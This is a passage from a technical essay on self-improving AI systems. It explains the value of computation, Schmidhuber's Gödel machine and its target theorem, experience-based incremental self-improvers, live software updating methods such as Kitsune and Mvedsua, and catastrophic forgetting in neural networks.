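How much capacity goes to learning also depends on the system's load. When there are more jobs than the processors can handle, the less valuable ones wait until they expire, and the system works only on its most urgent goals and most promising models. When it has spare capacity, it runs speculative jobs that may teach it something. Better models then let it do the same work with less computation, which frees capacity for more learning. Nivel and colleagues expect their systems to alternate between scarce and abundant capacity.

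In tests of conversation, a prototype called S1 watched two people talk through avatars in a virtual room and then took the place of one of them. In the first experiment, an interviewer told the other person to pick up coloured blocks and spheres and put them in particular places. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, and then played either part without error. In the second, the interviewer asked about recycling objects such as cans and bottles, with a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 started with no grammar, watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, and again played either part without error. When one interviewee deliberately took too long, S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun, although it had never encountered that situation.

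This was a real achievement for a program that started with a few goals, commands and models, but it is weaker evidence about how to divide capacity. S1 observed before it took over a role, so it had no minimum level of service to maintain during those 20 hours. Nivel and colleagues made no comparison with a fixed split and did not report what share of the computation went on learning. The people in the first experiment were two of the system's developers. The second task needed about 480 times as much observation as the first, and Nivel and colleagues say it was too early to judge whether the approach would scale.

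A queue also doesn't guarantee time for any task. If urgent work keeps arriving, learning may wait a long time, and a burst of learning may delay ordinary jobs. Nivel and colleagues had machinery such as power grids in mind, yet they restricted their design to missions that do not require strictly predictable behaviour. The grid program could use such a queue for its spare second, but it would still need a fixed reserve for its set points. The self-improvement is also "bounded" in that the designers bar the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations.

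### The value of a computation

Priorities like these are rules of thumb for estimating the value of a computation, a quantity Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) expresses it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

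Suppose the grid program can draw extra power from station A, with an expected benefit of 10, or from station B, with an expected benefit of 8. Another second of calculation would show whether B's benefit is really 5 or 11, which are equally likely. Half the time the program would switch to B and gain 1, so the calculation would raise the expected benefit by 0.5. If a second's delay reduces the benefit by 0.2, the net gain is 0.3 and the program should do the calculation. If the delay reduces it by 0.6, the program should not. If B's possible benefits were 7 and 9 instead, the program would choose A whatever it learned, so the calculation would be a waste however little benefit the delay lost. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, lists the same two reasons for leaving out a computation: it cannot make a difference, or the delay loses more than the computation gains.

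A calculation that improves the program benefits every later decision instead of just one, which is why the break-even formula multiplies the gain by the days that remain. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison to current AI agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, where reasoning, running tools, gathering evidence and checking results all delay the end of the task. Some of these steps also act on the world, since an agent may have to click on something to obtain an observation, and a tool that returns information may also carry out actions. Likewise, when a running system tests an improvement on its live task, the test takes time and can do damage.

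### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent could ask whether it is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Searching for the best sequence of computations instead does not help, because that problem is intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes, citing Russell and Wefald.

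Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, showed that deciding how to divide computing time can be hard even without uncertainty. In their example, a newspaper company has delivery trucks in three cities and a few hours of computing time to improve their routes. It knows exactly how much each hour will save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours, the best plan is entirely different, giving all six to the third city for a saving of 4.

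Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem of dividing time among tasks is NP-complete. No known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows, although there may be quick methods when the numbers involved are small. The problem is easy if every extra hour on a task brings less improvement than the one before, but they observe that real algorithms often break this condition because they need a set-up period before any improvement appears. Building a successor is an extreme case, since the successor contributes nothing until it is ready. A system that has to divide its spare capacity among several such projects therefore faces the hard version.

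*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that doing some reasoning about what to compute can work better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly. Horvitz and Breese keep the top level fast by deriving the formula for the best division in advance, so their program only has to insert the numbers. In the diagnostic example, this takes 0.01 seconds, against 9.16 for the reasoning it controls. The regress stops there because the designers have already made the remaining decisions.

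Russell and Subramanian also leave the choice of program to the designers, and they show how much extra computing speed this requires when the deadline is unknown. Their universal program runs, one after another, the programs that would be best for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules that take two, five and seven seconds, it runs the two-second rule twice and then the seven-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it has the best rule's answer after 2.75 seconds. The sequence that is best for a random deadline within ten seconds needs 7 seconds on the original machine to reach only the second-best answer. Hutter's process C uses the same doubling, and in both cases an agent needs about four times as much computation but does not have to work out how long to think.

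## When should it stop searching for improvements and switch?

If a system searching for better versions of itself adopts the first improvement it finds, it may miss a better one that it would have found by searching longer. But while it searches, it has to keep working with its current program. Hutter's algorithm avoids this choice because its search and its division of time never change. The Gödel machine can replace both, so Schmidhuber designed it to switch once it has proved that switching is worth more than continuing to search.

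### The parts of the machine

The machine is a computer that runs once, for T time steps, and T may be unknown in advance. At each step it carries out one elementary operation, which changes its state s, the string of bits that holds all its programs and data. The running software, p, is part of s. At the start, p contains two programs that share the processor. The first, e(1), is the initial policy for acting in the world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The second is a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite of p together with a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

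The candidate rewrite is a program, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog. Once it runs, it may change anything in p, including the proof searcher, but it cannot change the parts of the state that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. One of the simplest rewrites would only change how e and the proof searcher share the processor.

The machine judges rewrites by a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

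u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, t is the present step and r is the reward at each step. Computation lowers this sum in two ways. The designers can set a penalty for every hardware instruction, and each step spent searching uses up a step of the system's life when a better policy might have earned more reward.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, the initial software, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms include the rules of probability, so the machine can prove statements about expected reward even in a world it cannot fully predict. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber gives this answer to the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world.

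Hutter's search goes through all proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher runs short programs that write proofs, because a short program can produce a very long proof. It divides its time among them much as Levin search does. Suppose the programming language has eight instructions, and a ten-instruction program would write the required proof in about a million steps. That program's share of the time is 8⁻¹⁰, or about one part in a billion. The searcher finishes running it after at most 2.3 × 10¹⁵ steps, not counting the time spent undoing the effects of failed programs. At a billion steps a second this takes 26 days, and each further instruction in the program multiplies the wait by eight.

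### The target theorem

The machine may run switchprog only after proving a statement of one particular form, the target theorem. The statement concerns a single bit of the state, the switchbit, at some time t₁:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The left side is the expected utility if the machine transfers control to switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if it keeps its current software and continues searching.

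The time t₁ must be in the future because the machine keeps running while it reasons. Matching the symbols in a proof to the machine's real state takes time, and so does the switch. A proof that switching was a good idea a thousand steps ago is no use if the state has changed since.

An instruction named check() controls the timing of the switch. It first tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem, then whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If too little time remains, it exits and the search continues. Otherwise, it sets the bit, monitors the clock until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to switchprog.

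Suppose the searcher completes a proof at step 1,000,000 and check() needs 200 steps. If t₁ in the theorem is step 1,000,500, the machine sets the bit at step 1,000,200 and waits another 300 steps. If t₁ is step 1,000,100, the machine has to abandon the switch, however good the new program is. A much later t₁ would make a miss less likely, but the machine would then keep its old program longer than necessary and have to prove something about a more distant state. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the same deadline in its account of the Gödel machine, and uses that account to extend the optimality guarantee to a program of self-improvement through introspection.

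### Reading a state that keeps changing

To prove anything about its state at t₁, the machine needs to know something about its current state. In principle it could derive this from the initial state and the rules of the hardware, but it would have to retrace every step it has taken, and it could not derive inputs from the outside world that way. Schmidhuber therefore includes an instruction called state2theorem, which reads a stretch of memory and adds the result to the proof as a theorem labelled with a time. The machine can also run a program and use state2theorem to read the result, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program does.

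This is difficult because reading takes time and is itself a computation. The instruction pointer, for example, is a number that identifies the processor's next operation, so it changes at every operation. A routine that reads it needs many operations, so the value is out of date before the routine finishes. A stretch of memory may even contain the temporary variables of the routine that is reading it.

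The instruction state2theorem first checks whether the bits it is about to read could change while it reads them. If they could, it does nothing. Otherwise it returns a theorem with a time label that accounts for its own delay. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem that bits 6 to 9 of its state were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The 5,555 steps went to checking the bits and reading the clock.

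This leaves some of the state inaccessible. The hardware could periodically copy fast-changing values into a reserved area, which would give the machine recent values but not current ones. The machine can deduce other values by analysing its own code. Some may always be unavailable, so a target theorem often has to hold despite incomplete information about the machine's own state.

### In what sense the switch is optimal

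By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the machine switches after proving a target theorem, starting the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The rule is therefore not greedy in the sense of taking the first improvement that comes along, even though the target theorem mentions only one candidate.

The proof starts from the machine's choice at t₁, which is to switch or carry on. Carrying on includes everything the unchanged software would do later, such as finding other rewrites and switching to them, so the right side of the target theorem already accounts for every later candidate. If waiting for one of them were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

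Suppose the grid program has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of utility an hour. It has found rewrite A, which would raise this to 1.1 but delete the proof searcher. Switching now is worth 1,100. If another 100 hours of searching would produce rewrite B, which earns 1.3 an hour, then waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 1.3 = 1,270, and the target theorem for A is false. If B would take 800 hours to find, waiting is worth only 1,060, and the machine should switch to A. If A leaves the searcher intact, so that B still arrives after 100 hours, switching to A at once is worth 110 + 1,170 = 1,280, slightly more than waiting.

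The last case shows why Schmidhuber's machine needs no separate proof about later rewrites. The value of switching includes everything the new software later does, including its own future changes, so a rewrite that ruined the machine's later improvements would score badly from the start. The machine may also rewrite its utility function, but only if the change is worthwhile under the current one.

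The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If an axiom gives a power station's maximum output as 500 megawatts when it is only 400, the machine may reason flawlessly and still switch to a program that blacks out the grid. "Optimal" is also relative to the time and memory that remain and to the initial proof searcher, because the alternative to switching is whatever that searcher would find. A better searcher might have found a much better program.

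The decision to switch therefore depends on whether the machine can prove a limit on what it would achieve by continuing to search. It only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it is clearly worth making, whatever the exact utilities are.

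Small rewrites that leave other options open may also be easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber describes an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should set out now and settle the details on the way. Here he relaxes the target theorem by replacing > with ≥, so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

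### The lever

Schmidhuber also describes a case in which the proof is easy even though the initial policy is theoretically very strong. Let e(1) be AIXI(t,l), Hutter's version of AIXI for limited computing time. Before it acts, this policy checks every proof up to L bits long to find programs that provably do not overstate their future reward. This set-up takes on the order of L·2^L steps. Hutter disregards this time because it is a constant, but the Gödel machine's utility function counts every step.

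If the machine is in an environment where pressing a lever over and over earns the highest possible reward, and the axioms describe this simply enough, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing. Each step of set-up earns nothing, and no program the searcher might find later could earn more than pressing the lever does.

With L = 40, the set-up takes about 4.4 × 10¹³ steps, or just over 12 hours at a billion steps a second. Suppose the machine runs for 24 hours and the lever yields one unit a second. A machine that completes the set-up earns about 42,400 units. One that finds the proof after ten minutes and switches earns 85,800. The second machine might as well delete the proof searcher too, since nothing is left to improve.

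The example shows that a long-run guarantee can hold even when the machine loses a lot within one lifetime. But it is an easy case, because the machine has an axiom specifying the lever's reward, and the reward has a known maximum. Without that maximum, the machine has to rule out that more searching would find something better.

In a harder case, Schmidhuber's machine has a life of 100 years and might prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware. If it receives no reward in those 10 years, the new hardware has to raise its rate of reward by more than 11% over the remaining 90. The machine would have to treat the new computer as part of its environment, because its axioms fix how its own hardware works. To prove that the project will succeed, it would need axioms about materials, suppliers and construction, and nobody has written such axioms for the real world.

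### Improvements that the machine has to ignore

The optimality theorem applies to any switch the machine makes, but it does not guarantee that the machine will make one. A machine whose searcher never finds anything still satisfies the theorem. Schmidhuber does prove that the initial searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but in the example of the ten-instruction program, that factor is about a billion.

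Some improvements are out of reach even with unlimited time. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and one of these may be that a certain rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". A real machine also has to ignore every improvement whose proof does not fit into its memory or remaining life.

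That reply is too quick, because engineers rarely prove that a change is an improvement. They try it, measure the result and reverse it if it fails. Schmidhuber had built learning systems this way himself, using his earlier success-story algorithm, which periodically undoes self-modifications that have not been followed by faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the earlier method had solved a complex task in practice.

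Proofs have become easier to find since then. In 2006 Schmidhuber still had to answer the objection that automatic provers needed human help with any nontrivial theorem, but OpenAI's AI has since proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot fall below 9/4. A target theorem is a different kind of statement because it concerns one particular machine, including the prover running on it, and an environment. Someone first has to describe that environment in axioms, however good the prover is.

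In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) required statistical evidence instead of a proof. One part of their framework proposes changes, and a separate part confirms them against a stated objective. The framework also limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. A simple way to keep the chance of any wrong change in a series of 100 below 5% would be to allow each change a 0.05% chance of being wrong. Such strict tests need more data, so the system must either use more computation or miss real improvements. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off in numerical and synthetic experiments. Their guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's, but a system can obtain it from noisy measurements. Two recent kinds of coding agent, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, also use noisy measurements to choose their changes.

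### Towards a working Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, set out to build the original design and described the work to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His version has a solver that does the ordinary work, a searcher that looks for improvements, and a scheduler that divides time between them. The searcher can rewrite all three. If the scheduler splits the time equally, the solver runs at half speed until the first useful rewrite.

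Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also restated the target theorem in a form that is easier to program. It compares two descriptions of what the machine will do next. In one, the machine waits until a given time and runs switchprog. In the other, it carries on with the scheduler. One way to use the theorem is to pick a switching time far enough ahead that the comparison should finish first, then try both courses on a copy of the machine's state. If the comparison isn't finished by then, the searcher drops the candidate and starts on another.

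By October 2013, Steunebrink had finished the platform, a programming system called Sleight. A program running on it can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of which routines are waiting for others to finish. The program can cripple itself but cannot crash Sleight. Sleight cuts all computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million opportunities a second to examine itself. Steunebrink contrasts this with a machine that has full access to its own workings but may adjust itself only at two o'clock every night.

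By default, Sleight stops a process before another process examines it. It can also let the process resume at once, so a program examining itself can see changes caused by the examination. Schmidhuber's state2theorem does not read anything that might change in this way, whereas Sleight leaves the choice to the programmer. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning normally assumes its subject does not change, and that this assumption fails when the subject includes the reasoner. He also saw a danger in changing a running program instead of a copy, since an agent that disables itself may be unable to recover.

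The full Gödel machine was still under construction. Steunebrink was working on a description of Sleight's own rules that a program inside it could reason about. He thought Löb's theorem might cause trouble, because it limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound. He was also working on a system that improves through experience, which he described as "hedging my bets".

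### Many small changes

Three years later he argued for the second approach. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) object that a proof holds only under its assumptions, which are always incomplete when they concern the real world. They also cite the problem with Löb's theorem, and argue that the search is intractable unless the designers supply very powerful axioms. They complain that most research addresses only whether a finished candidate is safe to adopt, and neglects the period when a system has to find and test candidates while also attending to new inputs and other goals.

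Their alternative is a class of systems they call experience-based AI, or EXPAI. All the knowledge in such a system consists of "granules", small pieces that can predict what will happen or suggest how to reach a goal. The system changes itself by adding and deleting granules. It adds one as a possible explanation when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. As in Nivel and colleagues' system, new granules gain influence by predicting well, and the system deletes those that predict badly. Until a granule has a good record, it may only make predictions and cannot affect what the system does.

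Such a system runs old and new knowledge side by side and gradually gives control to whichever predicts better, so it never makes a single decision to stop searching and switch. A bad granule does little harm because it is small and starts without influence. The designers can also correct the system's goals while it runs, which Steunebrink and colleagues consider essential because the original goals may be flawed.

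Steunebrink and colleagues report no experiments on this class of systems. As a proof of concept they cite AERA, an architecture from earlier papers by Nivel and colleagues. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that an EXPAI system will keep improving by assuming that the world has regularities to exploit and is not too deceptive. They had only begun to develop a theory of how to test what such a system understands. In *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), Steunebrink says the remaining work is teaching and testing, which would take long hours with each machine.

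Testing in small steps can miss improvements that need several parts to change together, because each part alone may predict no better than what it replaces. It can also be slow to learn about rare events. On Nivel and colleagues' measure of reliability, a new rule needs nine correct predictions in a row to reach a rating of 0.9. If the grid program worked this way and required that rating before acting, a rule about evening demand could qualify in nine days, but a rule about the factory that closes every August would need nine years. A Gödel machine could prepare for the closure in the first year if its designers had put the factory's calendar into the axioms.

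## How can a system replace its parts without stopping or losing its state?

A Gödel machine switches to new software in one step, whereas Steunebrink's later design replaces its knowledge one granule at a time. Both systems need a description of the part they are changing, and both have the harder task of installing the replacement while other work continues.

### A program that contains its own text

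It may seem that no program could contain its complete text, because the copy would need a copy inside it, and so on forever. An instruction in English shows the way out:

Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces the instruction itself. The phrase occurs twice, first as a command and then as the text the command acts on, and neither occurrence contains the whole instruction. Self-printing programs, called quines, work the same way. If the working part of a program is 1,000 bits long, a stored copy of it takes about another 1,000 bits, and the program can assemble its full text from the two at any time.

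In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used this idea to design a machine that builds copies of itself. A constructor builds any machine from a description, a copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller runs the two in turn. The fourth part is a description of the other three, which the constructor reads to build new ones. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it instead of building it from instructions. If someone alters the description, the next machine has the alteration and passes it on.

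Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine's description of itself "no fundamental problem", since software can include a program that prints the software. Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick in an example where an agent and its universe are programs that refer to each other's source code. Yet they also write in *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

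Both claims are right, because source code is a fixed text, while a full simulation also has to reproduce the machine's state, meaning everything in its memory at each moment, including the simulation itself. A machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states. If the simulation leaves even one bit free for other work, it has at most 2^(N−1) states, so at least one of them must stand for two different states of the machine. The simulation also falls behind, because each simulated step takes several real ones.

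A program can still learn a lot about its future by reasoning that skips steps, such as proving that a loop will end instead of running it. MIRI allows that an agent could know the true physics and initial conditions of its world but work out their consequences only approximately. Similarly, the Gödel machine has an accurate description of its own rules and starting state but can work out only approximately what it will do.

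Some self-predictions fail because the system reacts to them, not because of their size. MIRI's example is a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. An agent that reads a prediction of its next action and then does something different is in the same situation. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system can refer to one of its parts without difficulty, but paradox may arise when it refers to the whole of itself. Engineers mostly avoid whole-system self-reference by leaving some part of the system fixed while they replace the rest.

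### Finding a safe moment

Dynamic software updating changes the code of a running program without shutting it down. The system has to find a moment when the affected part is idle, convert the old state to the new format, and redirect control to the new code. A careful design also keeps the old version so that the system can revert to it.

In *A model for change management* (1988), Kramer and Magee aimed to leave the system in a consistent state while disturbing its work as little as possible. They call the idle condition quiescence and developed it in *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990). A part is quiescent when it is not in an exchange with another part and will not start one, and no other part has begun or will begin an exchange that needs it. The grid program's forecasting routine becomes quiescent once it has delivered its forecast, provided the set-point routine will not request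 another until the replacement is ready.

A part can look idle without being quiescent. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a security component that issues a token to a client and later verifies it for a server. Between the two events, the component does nothing and stores nothing. But if an engineer replaces it during that gap with a version that uses different encryption, the new version cannot verify the old token and the whole system gets stuck. An and colleagues therefore use a monitor that tracks recent exchanges and allows the update only when no token is waiting to be verified. Replacing an AI agent while it waits for a tool to reply poses a similar problem, because its successor needs information about what the agent asked for and why.

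In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues applied updates from real releases to three server programs to find out how much timing matters. They tried every distinct moment during a suite of tests, 14.2 million in all, and 13% of the updates failed. In a simplified example, the old version of a server counts a request when reading it, and the new version counts it when sending the file. If the update arrives between those two steps, the server counts the request twice, although both versions are correct.

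A common automatic rule forbids an update while any function it changes is running or waiting to resume. This rule cut the failures to 495. But a server's main loop never finishes, so the rule would have blocked every update in the study if Hayden and colleagues had not first restructured the programs. Updates worked best at points that programmers chose by hand, at the start of each loop that handles requests, and none failed there. These points made up only 0.14% of the moments at which an update would have worked, but the loops repeat so often that the wait was usually under a millisecond, though a large file download could make it longer.

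Telephone exchanges have used this approach for decades. Ericsson designed the programming language Erlang for them, and Hayden and colleagues note that operators regularly use it to patch running systems. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, each of which might handle one phone call. The system can hold at most two versions of a module at once, so a process can finish its current work with the old code while new processes start with the new code. A long-running process switches when it makes a function call to the latest version, and a conversion function can convert its data for the new code. If a third version is loaded, the system ends any process still running the oldest, so new versions must not arrive faster than the slowest process can adopt them.

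### Moving the state across

Code is often much smaller than the data it works on. One version of Redis, a database that keeps its contents in memory, had about 13,400 lines of code, or about 0.4 megabytes if each line averages 30 characters. In one experiment, a store with a million entries took about 250 megabytes, roughly 600 times the size of the code.

The simplest solution is to keep the data outside the program. Facebook does this with Memcached, which holds frequently used data in memory. The data stay in a reserved area of memory while Memcached restarts, and the new version reconnects to them. This works only if the new version stores its data in exactly the same format. Suppose an old grid program records set points in megawatts and the new one records them as fractions of a station's maximum output. A set point of 300 megawatts at a 400-megawatt station must be converted to 0.75.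 Otherwise, the new program would read it as 300 times the maximum.

*Kitsune* (Hayden, Saur and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that makes such conversions in programs written in C. When an update is ready, the program continues to its next marked update point. If it has several threads running in parallel, each waits at its own update point until the rest reach theirs. Control then returns to a small driver, which loads the new version and starts it from the beginning while the old data are still in memory. Extra instructions stop the new version from creating fresh data. Instead, it follows the pointers (stored memory addresses) from one piece of old data to the next, converts any data whose format has changed, and corrects pointers to anything that has moved. It then goes to the point in its own code that matches where the old version stopped.

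Programmers still have to supply the conversion rules and mark the update points. For Snort, a network security program of about 215,000 lines, they changed 529 lines over four versions and wrote 297 lines of rules. Kitsune can replace everything except its 120-line driver, which stays fixed like the part of Hutter's algorithm that searches for proofs.

The pauses Hayden and colleagues measured were typically under 40 milliseconds and always under 400. Bazzi, Topp and Neamtiu argue that any program able to accept live updates must run somewhat slower in normal operation. If they are right, the slowdown can still be tiny. With Kitsune, the six programs ran between 2.2% faster and 2.35% slower, which is within the usual variation between runs.

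The pause can be much longer when there is more data to convert. In *Mvedsua*, Pina, Andronidis and colleagues measured a pause of 5.04 seconds when they used Kitsune to update a Redis store with a million entries. Hayden and colleagues had earlier changed 42 lines of Redis so that an update no longer had to visit every entry, and update time then did not grow with the size of the store. A pause of 40 milliseconds would make no difference to the grid program, but a pause of five seconds would make it miss at least one round of set points.

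### Running both versions at once

Mvedsua shortens the pause by updating a copy of the running program. The original, called the leader, keeps serving users and writes its inputs and results to a buffer. The copy, called the follower, converts its state and then works through the buffer until it has caught up. Both versions then process the same inputs, and the system compares their behavior. If the follower crashes or differs from the leader in a way that hasn't been allowed, the system deletes it and continues with the leader, which has lost nothing. Otherwise, an operator makes the new version the leader and keeps the old one as follower for a while before removing it.

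With this method, the longest delay in the Redis experiment fell from 5.04 seconds to 0.117 seconds, about the same as with no update. But that required a 512-megabyte buffer, twice the size of the store. With a 32-megabyte buffer, the delay was 5.33 seconds because the buffer filled up and the leader had to wait for the follower. An update that converts every entry also leaves nearly two full copies of the data in memory. Updating a 250-megabyte store without a noticeable pause may therefore require about a gigabyte of memory.

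Running two versions also takes processing capacity. Redis handled 73,000 operations a second normally and 43,000 with both versions running, a loss of about 42%, even though each thread had its own processor core. The losses for the other servers ranged from 25% to 52%. A 42% loss would put a system with a service floor of 0.75 below that floor if it ran on a single, fully loaded machine. If ten machines shared the work and updated one at a time, the loss would be only about 4% of the total. With only one version running, Mvedsua reduced throughput by 3% to 9%.

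The follower also has to be faster than the leader or it never catches up. In the Redis experiment it needed 6.2 seconds to update and could then process the backlog at about twice the speed at which the leader had produced it. If an update takes U seconds and the follower works r times as fast as the leader, catching up takes another

U / (r − 1) seconds

The backlog clears in 6.2 seconds with r = 2 and in 62 seconds with r = 1.1. It never clears if r is 1 or below. A successor that makes better decisions by calculating longer is likely to be slower than the system it replaces, so it would need more hardware for the handover or have to skip part of the backlog.

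Pina and colleagues tested whether the system could recover from real and realistic errors. One new version of Redis crashed on a certain faulty command, and one conversion freed memory that the program was still using. In both cases the old version kept running and users noticed nothing. A third error depended on timing, so the system waited half a second and tried again. It always succeeded eventually, after a median of two retries and a maximum of eight.

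Comparing versions is less useful for judging whether an improvement is good. The new version is supposed to behave differently, so programmers have to write rules for which differences are acceptable. While the old version leads, these rules can also make the new one reject any command the old one would not recognize, which leaves the new features untested. Once the new version leads and uses such a feature, the old version often cannot follow and has to be deleted, so the system may lose the chance to go back the first time it uses a new feature. Pina and colleagues needed fewer than one rule per update on average for a file server, but an agent that changes how it plans would differ from its predecessor in nearly every decision.

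### Why no general test can exist

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, call an online change valid if the updated program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached on its own. They proved that whether a change is valid is undecidable, so no program can correctly determine for every proposed update whether it is safe in this sense.

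The halting problem shows why no program can correctly test every update for validity. Suppose the system is about to run an arbitrary program Q when the update takes effect. It must finish Q before entering the main loop of the new version, which never runs Q. The system reaches a state of the new version only if Q eventually stops, so the update is valid exactly when Q halts. A perfect test for validity could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

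Any automatic check must therefore allow some bad updates, forbid some good ones, or both, as Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions*. However, Gupta and colleagues also found conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language, where programs consist of procedures that call each other. A system that accepts only updates meeting such conditions will reject some good ones, much as a Gödel machine misses improvements that it cannot prove beneficial.

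The definition of validity also has problems. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues) discusses a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one computer. If a computer already has more connections than the limit and keeps them open, the updated server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached if it had run from the start, so the update is invalid. An update that cut off every user would be valid, even though the reason for updating the server while it ran was to keep users connected.

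Hayden, Magill and colleagues think that programmers should state what each update has to preserve. In a database, for example, a value stored before the update should still be there afterwards, whatever else happened in between. Their tool merges the old program, the new program and the code that converts state between them into a single program that can switch versions at any permitted point. Existing verification tools can then check the property for all those points together. These tools found errors in the conversion code, including some that had not been planted as tests. Checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version. The checks covered the servers' main functions but not their network code. A self-improving system could use the same method if someone had written down the properties its updates must preserve.

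### When training overwrites old skills

With Redis, an engineer can replace the code and keep the data. A neural network has no such division, because its weights hold both its skills and much of its knowledge. Training it on something new changes weights that it also uses for old tasks, so it may lose abilities that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then quickly lost that skill while learning to add two.

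A model with two weights can show the effect. Suppose the grid program predicts extra demand by adding a weight for evenings to a weight for cold weather. In winter it trains only on cold evenings, when extra demand is 10 units, and it learns weights of 5 and 5. In summer it trains only on warm evenings, when extra demand is 9. This raises the evening weight to 9 but leaves the cold weight at 5, because no summer example involves cold. On the first cold evening of the next winter, the program predicts 14 instead of 10.

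Weights of 9 and 1 would have let the model fit both summer and winter perfectly. It forgot winter because the summer training did not penalize errors on it. Training on a mixture of old and new examples would have found the right weights, but in a long-lived system this requires much more training. If each of 100 updates adds one unit of material and repeats all the earlier material, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050 units of training instead of 100.

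Most deployed models avoid the problem by keeping their weights fixed while in use, though researchers have tried many ways of changing them. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish methods that change a model's state from those that only use more computation on each answer and usually leave no lasting trace. The first group includes changes to a few layers, to all the weights, or to an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the original ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter made of two thin matrices of width 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. The adapter takes little memory, and deleting it restores the original model, but the model can still forget what it has learned while the adapter is attached.

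During use, a model seldom has correct answers to learn from, so some of the methods that Niu and colleagues describe train it to be more confident in its own predictions. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the update might move them to 0.9 and 0.1. This helps if the first answer is right, but otherwise the model becomes more certain of a mistake.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT took a different approach with SEAL, a system in which a language model read a passage, wrote training material about it, and updated its weights with that material. Reinforcement learning rewarded material that improved the model's later answers. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Testing each proposed update took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than the grid program's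 four-second round. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

### Memories made for another model

A system can avoid some forgetting by storing knowledge outside the weights, but a new model may not be able to use what the old one stored. The clearest case is the cache that a language model builds as it processes text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model stores lists of numbers calculated with its weights, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every new token. A model with different weights would have calculated different numbers, so it may process the old cache incorrectly even if the format is right. If the new model has more layers, the cache doesn't fit at all.

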